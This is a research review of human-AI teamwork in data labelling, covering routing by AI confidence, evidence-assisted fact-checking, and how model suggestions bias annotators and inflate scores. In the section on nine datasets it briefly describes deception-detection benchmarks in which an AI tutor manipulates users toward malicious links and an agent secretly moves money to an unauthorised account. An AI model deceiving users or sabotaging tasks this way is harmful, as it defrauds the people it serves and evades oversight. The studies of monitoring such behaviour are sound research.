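The last round of the study provides a fairer comparison because the unaided raters and the three assisted groups were all recruited from the same open pool at about the same time, with 3.6 ratings per sentence in each group. The table shows the accuracy of the whole set of labels when the raters' majority votes replaced the AI's labels on the 280 sentences.

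| Raters who labelled the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| First round, unaided | 89.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence condition | 91.3% |
| Last round, unaided | 90.3% |
| Last round, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Last round, with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Last round, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Unaided raters in the last round closed half of the two-point gap between 89.3% and 91.3%, with fewer ratings per sentence. Evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The two groups that saw evidence but no verdict had the same help but differed by 0.8 points, so changes in the raters and the number of votes made more difference than the evidence did.

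The ten groups in the second round support assistance more strongly than the 91.3% figure does, because the researchers ran them side by side and spread people with earlier experience evenly across them. They show a six-point gain in individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, which make up about 15% of the set, so the gain adds roughly 0.9 points to overall accuracy. This is much smaller than the apparent gain between rounds, but it is a better estimate of how much the evidence helped raters with little practice.

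None of the later rounds used new sentences. People kept their advantage on the 280 sentences when these were rated again, but the AI's labels and the reference labels stayed the same. A proper test of the routing threshold would need sentences that were not used to choose it.

### What changed when raters had practice

The accuracy of individual unaided ratings on the whole set rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% in the last, which is about as accurate as the second round's raters had been with evidence.

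Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The fullest version of the help, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%, though they were still more accurate than the AI on those sentences. The same help without the confidence score had no significant effect.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, either on this task or on similar fact-checking tasks that other teams had run. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a similar result from another fact-checking project, where workers who returned gave better ratings than those who took part once, and also attributes it to experience. Neither comparison rules out self-selection, since the raters who came back may have been more able or more motivated from the start.

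Raters may have learned the rules of the task as well as how to check facts. They could mark a sentence as not requiring assessment, but the researchers always counted this answer as wrong because the reference raters had found something to check in every sentence. The AI never gave that answer on the test set. A person who learned to avoid it would score higher without becoming better at judging evidence.

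Some raters may also have learned from the assistant. People could join more than one experiment in the last round, and every experiment used the same 1,918 sentences, so a rater in the unaided group may have seen the assistant's search queries and quotations earlier and copied its methods. If so, the comparison would understate how much the assistant helped raters over the course of the study.

A benefit measured with new raters may not last. A team that employs inexperienced crowd workers has some reason to show them quotations and hide the AI's verdict when the AI is unsure about a sentence. For raters with months of experience, there is no comparable evidence that quotations help, and some evidence that showing the full output does harm. Across all sentences, even assisted raters were less accurate than the AI alone, so neither kind of team could expect to pass the complementarity test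 without routing.

### How raters used the evidence

The DeepMind results show how often raters were right but little about how they reached their answers. Raters reported their confidence, rated how helpful the assistant was and could leave comments, but the analysis concentrates on accuracy and time. A rater who saw quotations about strawberries may have worked out the answer from them, opened the linked pages, or guessed the hidden verdict from the AI's choice of quotations.

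If raters had mainly guessed the AI's verdict, they should have become less accurate when it was wrong, but they did not. This evidence is only indirect because, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the AI can find good quotations and then draw the wrong conclusion from them. They classified the help as right or wrong by the AI's final verdict, so raters may have seen accurate and useful evidence for some of the "AI wrong" sentences.

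Si and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions, and the answers suggest that source material changes how people catch an AI's mistakes. When people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation correctly rejected it, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. Among people who also had the passages, 64% of correct rejections relied mostly on the passages. With a passage, people can catch a wrong explanation even if it doesn't contradict itself.

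In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether people read what they are given. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could click to open. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw neither.

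Participants accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of its certainty and 36% with no explanation. These differences were not significant, so explanations did not clearly increase over-reliance when the documents were one click away. But explanations did reduce reading, as 83% of participants without one opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups.

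This doesn't contradict the harm that Jain and colleagues found. Warren and colleagues showed every participant a verdict, so their experiment tested the effect of adding an explanation, not of hiding the verdict. Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, whereas a labelling job requires an answer. In an earlier pilot, people were asked to label claims as true or false with no time limit, but they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim to make people pay more attention to the AI's output.

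The pilot suggests that some people will work from the evidence if they have time, but reading it does not guarantee good judgment. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. The assistant at DeepMind showed where its quotations came from, and it came with warnings that a genuine quotation could still be untrustworthy or irrelevant. Even so, an AI that chose convincing but unrepresentative quotations could mislead raters without showing them a verdict. Measuring that risk would require checking the quotations as well as the AI's final verdict.

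## Human and AI judgment across nine datasets

At DeepMind, routing raised accuracy because people did better than the AI on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage across a much wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and found little. Their 1,886 items come from nine datasets that test knowledge, factual accuracy, long-document understanding and deception detection. The best method of combining human and AI answers beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points, or about four items in 952.

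### People and GPT-5-mini compared

The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its label. The researchers also recruited 420 people through Prolific and used the majority answer of three people as the human label for each item. They set up their routing rules on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 60%.

| Dataset | Task | Test items | People | GPT-5-mini |
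|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 180 | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Facts that may take several searches | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Puzzles and other reasoning tasks | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
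| Hidden Agenda | Is an AI tutor manipulating its user? | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Is a chatbot promoting a false answer? | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Is an AI agent secretly doing a harmful task? | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All except SimpleQA Verified | | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA Verified out of the routing tests because the AI made almost no mistakes on it. People outscored the AI only on Hidden Agenda, by 50 items to 49. They came within nine points of it on Web of Lies and within seven on Humanity's Last Exam, where both people and the AI got most questions wrong.

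The SHADE-Arena scores are hard to interpret. About two-thirds of the transcripts were labelled deceptive, so a rater who called every one suspicious would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than either the people or the AI. The reference labels may partly explain the low scores. A transcript counted as deceptive if the agent completed its secret task and as innocent otherwise, so a rater who noticed a failed attempt at sabotage could be marked wrong for reporting it.

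The human scores also depend on the conditions participants worked under. They averaged about three minutes per item, far less than it takes to read a QuALITY story. The instructions let them use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI, so they may have used a model for some of the "unaided" answers.

### The most that routing could add

The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items. The complementarity region, where the AI was wrong and people were right, held another 8.9%. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer when either party had it, would therefore score

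$$68.9\%+8.9\%=77.8\%$$

On the remaining 22% of items both answers were wrong, so no choice between them could help.

A real router also sometimes replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong human one. The totals imply that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28% of items. When only one of them was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, so a router needs good evidence before choosing the human answer over the AI's.

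Xu and colleagues tried three routing rules based on confidence. The simplest used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and the other two also considered people's confidence. The best result was 69.3%, and the rules kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of items. Of the four items gained, three came from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond, where the correct answer was always the first option on the screen.

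A difference of four items could easily be luck. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,500 items to detect a gain as large as the one from routing at DeepMind, but they had only 952 for testing. They estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points. A standard significance test gives a positive result 5% of the time when there is no gain, so the study could hardly distinguish a gain that small from none.

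### Why confidence did not identify the useful items

An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing because it is the same on every item. Routing requires confidence that is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

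Xu and colleagues rescaled GPT-5-mini's confidence, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 points to 8. Rescaling barely improves the AUC, though, because it leaves the items in almost the same order. On the three deception datasets, all 39 confidence measures they tried had an AUC of about 0.5. In SHADE-Arena, the AI was confident even though it was wrong about 40% of the time.

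Elsewhere confidence was more informative. The researchers picked out the 191 items on which the AI was least confident for its dataset, and even among these the AUC was about 0.8. (Some of that may only reflect lower confidence on the harder datasets.) Routing still gained little, because people found these items difficult too. The published scores for the 122 of them in the test set imply this breakdown:

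| Who was right | Low-confidence items |
|---|---|
| Both | 24 |
| Only the AI | 22 |
| Only the people | 19 |
| Neither | 57 |

Most of the AI's advantage over people disappeared on the 122 low-confidence items, but sending them all to people would have gained 19 right answers and lost 22. At DeepMind, by contrast, people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences. Of the roughly 85 test items in the complementarity region, only 19 were among those 122 items.

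Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with Sonnet, which answered each question five times. They looked at questions where no more than three of the five answers agreed and either Sonnet or the people were right, but not both. On cultural knowledge, people were right on 33 of these questions and Sonnet on 17, while on reasoning puzzles, people were right on 11 and Sonnet on 17. Low confidence is a sign that the AI may be wrong, but routing a question well also depends on whether a person would be right.

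The content of an item might indicate whether a person or the AI will judge it better. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when an assistant was trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. In FACTS Search, all 12 items that only people got right needed just one search. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written instructions for a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which used them to route items from the same datasets to people or the AI. This routing averaged about one point below the AI alone.

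### What better confidence could add

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much people gain when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Their 110 participants watched short animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 rounds, they learned the correct colour. Each participant worked with one of five AI assistants, whose accuracy and AUC the researchers had set.

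| AI accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The first four assistants were equally accurate, but people's final scores ranged from 67% to 78%. When the assistant's confidence was uninformative, people beat the AI by only one point. The fifth assistant was 11 points less accurate than the others but helped people as much as the best of them.

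A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose people can tell exactly when the AI is right, and use their own answer the rest of the time. If the AI's accuracy is $A$ and people's accuracy on the items it gets wrong is $h$, they will score

$$A+(1-A)h$$

If people do as well on those items as they do overall, this gives 84% for the fourth assistant and 81% for the fifth. An 11-point drop in the AI's accuracy lowers the result by only three points, because people make up most of the difference. The participants fell somewhat short of both figures, so they did not use the AI's confidence perfectly.

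The benefit depends on $h$. In Xu and colleagues' low-confidence group, people were right on only 19 of the 76 items that the AI got wrong (25%), so even perfect confidence would have helped less. The dot-counters also had immediate feedback, which annotators rarely get.

### Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people more accurate on the low-confidence items. They showed 46 new participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. With this help, individual answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without it and 37.7% for the AI alone, which at face value passes the complementarity test.

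Assisted people scored 0.6 points higher than the AI. Three people answered each of the 122 items, so the difference is two answers out of 366. By majority vote, the assisted people got 47 items right and the AI got 46. The standard error of an accuracy score on 122 items is about 4.4 points, so assisted people could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the AI.

The improvement over unaided people is larger, but it falls from ten percentage points to three under majority voting. Voting raised unaided accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% and left assisted accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.5%. People who had seen the same two suggestions probably made more of the same mistakes, which voting cannot correct. A team that collects several labels per item should therefore measure the accuracy of the combined label, because assistance may improve it much less than it improves individual labels.

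The gain was also concentrated on items where it was least useful.

| AI's own answer | Items | People without help | People shown two answers | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 24 |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 12 |

Two-thirds of the extra right answers were on items the AI had got right, where a developer could have used its label. The gain on the other items was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

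Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, because participants chose one of the suggestions 61% of the time even when the AI's own answer was wrong. But accuracy on those items did not fall, so on average people did not over-rely on the AI. Accuracy had little room to fall, since unaided people were right on only 19% of these items. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided raters were right more often on the items the AI got wrong, and raters who saw suggestions did much worse on those items than unaided raters did.

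Assistance did harm on 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, though. On these items, neither suggestion was right, and the assisted majority gave a wrong answer where the unaided majority had been right. Eight of the 15 came from FACTS Search. On another 24 items, the assisted majority adopted a correct suggestion that unaided people had missed, and on 20 it passed over a correct suggestion. In some of those 20 cases the correct answer was listed second, so participants may have anchored on the first. Order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues' raters also overlooked correct alternatives when the order was random.

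### Splitting questions into subtasks

In a third arrangement, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them itself. Another 59 participants had to answer any subtask on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and could correct its answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The table shows how many low-confidence items each arrangement got right, with people's answers combined by majority vote.

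| Dataset | Items | Unaided people | AI alone | Two answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

Subtasks worked best on FACTS Search, where many questions chain several facts together and each fact can be looked up separately. GPT-5-mini passed nearly half of those subtasks to people. The team beat unaided people by only two items and the AI by only five. On QuALITY, the team matched the AI, but people answered just 0.5% of the subtasks, so that score is little evidence about human judgment.

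The GPQA questions often required people to weigh several technical constraints at once, which isn't possible when a question is split into separate subtasks. On some questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with high confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion.

All 17 final answers on deception were wrong. GPT-5-mini had broken down the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The ten subtasks covered topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and was confident enough to answer all of them itself. Someone guessing yes or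 no would normally get several items right, so a score of zero suggests a fault in the procedure more than poor judgment by the participants.

Shi and colleagues later changed the procedure so that the model stated the overall question and explained how each subtask related to it. With subtasks from Gemini, people scored 71.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with about 61% unaided. The complete failure was therefore avoidable, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%. Across all eight of their datasets, people's accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong was 36.2% unaided and 21.8% with subtasks. People mostly reviewed answers that the model had already filled in, so this version had much the same weakness as showing them suggestions. (These comparisons are observational, like the others in that study.)

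### What a stronger AI would change

GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, so its scores don't reliably show how people compare with a current AI rater. People's narrow lead on Hidden Agenda could easily disappear, and a newer model's confidence might be more informative about deception. The maximum gain from combining human and AI judgments would also change, because the complementarity region can't be larger than the AI's error rate. If an AI is right 95% of the time, perfect selection can add at most five points. On SimpleQA Verified, the limit was already 1.7 points with GPT-5-mini.

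The region will not necessarily shrink in published studies, however, because researchers choose which items to test. Shi and colleagues used the newer Sonnet 4.6 and found a region of 12.7%, with which a perfect router would reach 78.0%. But they had looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70% and rejected some on which it scored above 95%. Their result shows that people can still correct a newer model on difficult items, but not how common such items are in ordinary labelling.

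On those items, pairing a model with people was more useful than pairing it with a second model. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Perfect selection between the two models would have scored 74.9% on the test items, while perfect selection between people and either model would have scored at least 78.1%.

A stronger AI is less likely to remove the difficulty of routing, because a router has to predict when people will be right as well as when the AI will be wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and only 0.64 for the level of agreement among the human raters. Better human raters would help with any model. Xu and colleagues' participants were non-specialists who had three minutes and a search engine, and chemists or physicists would probably correct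 more of an AI's mistakes on GPQA Diamond.

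## Suggested labels in subjective text annotation

Xu and colleagues could score people and GPT-5-mini against answers fixed in advance, but many labelling jobs have no such answers. For example, careful readers can disagree about which themes a speaker raises or what attitude a comment expresses. Researchers usually take the majority choice of several annotators as the reference label. If those annotators saw a model's suggestions, the labels later used to evaluate the model will partly reflect those suggestions.

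Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. (The abstract published with the conference version gives 350 workers.) The texts came from two series of recorded community conversations. In New York, residents discussed the pandemic and their vaccination decisions. Before the 2021 mayoral election in Boston, residents there discussed problems in marginalised communities.

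Each series had a codebook, a list of themes with definitions. The New York codebook had 20 themes, such as "Employers" and "Mistrust or Skepticism", and the Boston one had 41. The researchers sampled 200 excerpts from each series, and five people labelled each excerpt with every theme they thought applied.

The main experiment used the New York excerpts and had four groups. The first saw no suggestions. The second saw a line of text listing the themes GPT-4 had chosen, and the third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. The fourth saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers then repeated the plain-text version twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, and once with GPT-4's suggestions on the Boston excerpts.

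### How far the labels moved

Schroeder and colleagues measured the overlap between the model and the crowd. If $A$ is the set of themes the model suggested for an excerpt and $H$ is the set the crowd chose, the overlap is

$$R=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|A|}$$

This is the share of the model's suggestions that the crowd also chose, averaged over the excerpts. The share depends on how many annotators have to choose a theme before it counts as the crowd's choice.

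| What annotators saw | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's suggestions, in any of the three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |

At least three of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without suggestions, and more than 80% when the themes were already highlighted. All five chose 8% of the themes without suggestions and 38% with them. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with a majority choosing 65% of its themes.

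The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds. Part of the difference may be because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. Assisted annotators were more confident in their answers and felt that they understood the community better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators did, but the researchers built those checks from excerpts on which almost everyone agreed, so the checks are a poor measure of judgment on contested excerpts.

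The shift would also change a social scientist's conclusions. Unaided annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motives in the codebook. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19, level with the second most common motive. A health department using the second set of labels might decide that publishing more studies would persuade people to get vaccinated, though it would have little reason to think so from the first set.

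### A higher score for the same answers

Researchers often grade a model on this kind of task with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is now recall,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 when the model's labels match the reference labels exactly, and a model needs both high precision and high recall to score near 1.

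"Basing decisions on data" shows how suggestions affect the score. GPT-4's published F1 scores on this theme are 0.36 against the unaided crowd and 0.81 against the assisted crowd. Both scores follow if GPT-4 suggested the theme for 18 excerpts. (An appendix gives 12, but a model with 12 labels could not score above 0.77 against a crowd with 19.)

| Reference labels | Excerpts with the theme | Also labelled by GPT-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
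|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided crowd | 4 | 4 | 22% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions | 19 | 15 | 83% | 79% | 0.81 |

GPT-4's 18 labels are the same in both rows. Fourteen of them count as false alarms when compared with the unaided crowd's labels, but only three do when compared with the labels annotators gave after seeing the suggestions.

Across all 20 themes, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels it had influenced. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the same comparison. The increase was largest on "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. On discussion of life after the pandemic, GPT-4 scored 0.81 against both sets of labels.

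A team that asks people to review a model's labels, and then reports how often the reviewed labels match the model's, is in effect testing the model on labels it helped to write. The team could conclude from a score of 0.79 that the model is nearly ready to work alone, when much of that score reflects how persuasive the suggestions were. The reviewed labels would probably favour the model that made the suggestions over its competitors. GPT-4 and Llama scored almost the same against labels that people had assigned without suggestions.

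### How a team can pass the test by mistake

Contaminated reference labels can also make a team look complementary when it isn't. Suppose an unaided crowd and an AI each label the same 100 excerpts for one theme and agree on 70. A second crowd, which sees the AI's suggestions, gives the shared answer on those 70. On the other 30, it agrees with the AI 20 times and with the unaided crowd 10 times.

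The table scores these three sets of labels against different references.

| Reference labels | Unaided crowd | AI | Assisted crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaided crowd's own labels | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Another crowd that saw the same suggestions | 80 | 90 | 94 |
| Experts who saw no suggestions | 88 | 82 | 84 |

In the first row, the unaided crowd is its own reference, so no team could pass.

In the second row, the reference comes from another assisted crowd, which also sided with the AI on 20 of the 30 disputed excerpts. The two assisted crowds made the same choice on 24 of the 30, because most people found only some of the AI's suggestions convincing. The assisted crowd therefore scores 94 and beats both the AI and the unaided crowd. We can't yet tell from the example whether any of these labels are right.

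In the third row, experts agree with the unaided crowd on 18 of the disputed excerpts and with the AI on 12. The assisted crowd followed the AI two-thirds of the time whether the AI was right or wrong, so it matches the experts on 8 of the 12 and 6 of the 18. This gives it a total of 84, compared with 88 for the unaided crowd. By the experts' standard, the suggestions made the labels worse. But the same labels pass the complementarity test by four points when the reference comes from people who had read the same suggestions.

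### Whether the new labels were better

The movement towards GPT-4's labels could be an improvement. Unaided annotators had to check each excerpt against 20 themes in under a minute, and a suggestion may have drawn annotators' attention to a theme they would otherwise have overlooked. GPT-4 appears to have applied "Basing decisions on data" to all four excerpts in which the unaided crowd found it. This would be expected if GPT-4 detected the theme in other excerpts where people missed it, but also if it applied the theme too broadly.

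Some suggestions look wrong. In a sample screen from the experiment, a speaker praises an organisation because it runs children's activities and people who go there get jobs. GPT-4 suggested the theme "Employers", which the codebook reserves for people who mention their workplace as a factor in a health decision. The speaker mentions no such decision in the visible excerpt.

The codebook does not always give a clear answer, though. It defines "Reducing barriers", a theme about the role of community organisations, as the mention of a barrier or struggle, and its example is a person whose doctor did not listen. An annotator following the theme's name would exclude that example, while one following the definition would include it. When the instructions are this loose, the majority label from five unaided annotators reflects how they happened to read them, so a departure from it is not necessarily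 harmful.

Testing whether the suggestions improved the labels requires a third set of labels, from people who took no part in either the unaided or the assisted work. The acceptance rate can't show this, because people accept both good suggestions and plausible bad ones. Nor can the annotators' own ratings of the suggestions, which on average fell between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful.

Labels suitable for scoring the crowd and the models may already exist. Before the experiment, community workers in New York wrote the codebook and used it to label quotes from the conversations. They knew the community, had defined the themes, and had not seen any of the experiment's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues did not score the crowd or the models against these labels. If the labels cover enough of the 200 excerpts, researchers could still do so without hiring new annotators.

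A community worker who picked out striking quotes for a report may not have marked every theme in every excerpt, so a missing label would not necessarily mean that the theme was absent. The comparison would also depend on whether several workers had labelled the same quote. Even so, the community workers' labels are a better basis for comparison than a second model's. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, so Llama's labels would tend to confirm the changes that GPT-4 had caused.

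Another option is to have an expert review the items on which the annotator and the model disagree. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a multilingual dataset for classifying speakers by what they say, did this after its annotators had made their first judgments without seeing the model's. The model's labels included some that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This takes less work than labelling everything again, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the annotator and the model share.

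### Why agreement can mislead

Labelling teams often use agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. This is sound when the annotators work independently, because people who reach the same answer separately probably have a common reason for it. Annotators who have all read the same suggestion are no longer independent, and the suggestion may be why they agree.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, and four of the seven they scored were deliberately wrong. The task was not subjective, since an expert answer key already existed.

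| Error in the suggestion | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

Workers caught most of the errors they could see by comparing the suggestion with the table, but missed most of those they had to apply a definition to find. Thematic labelling consists almost entirely of applying definitions, so it probably resembles the last row more than the first.

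Collecting more labels would not have solved the problem. If five workers each have a 31% chance of catching an error, and they judge independently, the chance that at least three of them catch it is

$$10(0.31)^3(0.69)^2+5(0.31)^4(0.69)+(0.31)^5\approx 0.18$$

A majority of the five would therefore approve the wrong number 82% of the time, and all five would approve it in about one case in six.

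Workers who distrusted AI did better in this experiment than those who liked it. A team should be careful about recruiting sceptics on the basis of this result, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured people who tended to reject them. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions, and with a more accurate model that habit could cause more errors than it prevented. The experiment had no group that labelled without AI, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed overall.

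High agreement can also hide ambiguity in the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowd workers disagreed with each other more on texts that also divided language models. Some disagreement therefore comes from the text itself, and a developer can learn that a text is ambiguous when five people dispute its label. If all five accept the same suggested label, the dataset no longer contains that information.

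In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found such a loss in a group of annotators who first labelled social media comments about the housing market unaided, then corrected a language model's labels on a second set. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar change between the two sets, so a difference in the comments is an unlikely explanation. The annotators had more practice by the second round, which may account for part of the rise in agreement. Because the assisted round came last, the experiment cannot show whether their judgment stayed changed once the suggestions were gone.

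### When the suggestions carry expert knowledge

An earlier study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021; a different Beck), found that suggestions improved both accuracy and agreement. In it, 21 social science students labelled tweets as supporting pandemic measures, opposing them, mentioning them neutrally or having nothing to do with them.

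Four researchers first labelled 200 tweets and settled their disagreements. A language model trained on these tweets supplied the suggestions. One group of students saw no suggestions, one saw suggestions from this fixed model, and one saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's own labels in the second half of the work. To check quality, the researchers mixed 60 of the expert-labelled tweets into every student's task. Agreement is reported as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

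| Group | Accuracy on the 60 tweets | Agreement | Suggestions that matched the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 | – |
| Fixed model | 91% | 0.78 | 97% |
| Updated model | 83% | 0.65 | 94% |

The reference labels came from people who had seen no suggestions, so the gain of 20 points is not circular in the way that GPT-4's higher F1 score was. But the model had learned from the experts' labels, and the 60 test tweets came from the same expert-labelled set, so its suggestions nearly matched the reference labels. The assisted students scored 91%, which was better than the unaided group but below the 97% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. The result therefore shows augmentation but not complementarity. The choice of test tweets also made the model look unusually accurate, since it scored only 68% in the researchers' own test on held-out tweets.

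Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first half of the work and 72% in the second, so they didn't become less critical over time. Their most frequent correction was to mark a tweet as unrelated when the model had labelled it a neutral comment. The model may have done so because the tweet contained a word such as "measures". One such tweet said that extraordinary times called for extraordinary measures and that a Hamburg bar now had a working lock on its door. The model was wrong on roughly a third of new tweets, so a rejection rate of about 28% is plausible, but it doesn't show that students rejected the right suggestions.

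Better evidence comes from the tweets outside the quality check. The researchers trained new models on each group's labels for those tweets and tested them against the experts' labels. Models trained on the assisted groups' labels did better than those trained on the unaided group's. The students had apparently picked up some of the experts' way of reading tweets from the suggestions, and their labels reflected it even for tweets that no expert had seen.

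This may explain why the study looks so different from the one by Schroeder and colleagues. The German model had 200 examples of what the experts meant by each label. GPT-4 had the codebook but no labelled examples from the people who wrote it, so annotators who followed its suggestions moved towards GPT-4's reading of the codebook. Whether a shift towards the model is an improvement depends largely on where the model learned the task.

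Agreement would have been a poor guide even here. The four researchers who wrote the guidelines had a kappa of only 0.54 on the full set of 200 tweets, while students with the fixed model reached 0.78 on the 60 they shared. The students are unlikely to have understood the categories more consistently than the people who invented them, but unlike the researchers, they had the model as a common source of answers.

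### Small studies with expert analysts

Crowd workers and students might follow suggestions because they don't know the subject. Choi and colleagues tested four policy experts in 2024 and found that the experts also moved towards a model's labels, while working faster. With only four people, one quick or easily persuaded analyst could change the result.

In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted the design for six analysts reading improvement plans by Missouri school principals. The analysts first drew up a list of 13 topics, then marked which topics appeared in each section of 12 further plans. Each analyst labelled some plans unaided, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and a warning about anchoring.

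| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's labels | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

When assisted, the analysts agreed more with the AI and with each other, and the warning made almost no difference. The AI also appeared better when scored against their assisted labels instead of their unaided ones, with precision rising from 0.68 to 0.84 and recall from 0.55 to 0.69. The scoring problem therefore affects analysts as well as crowd workers.

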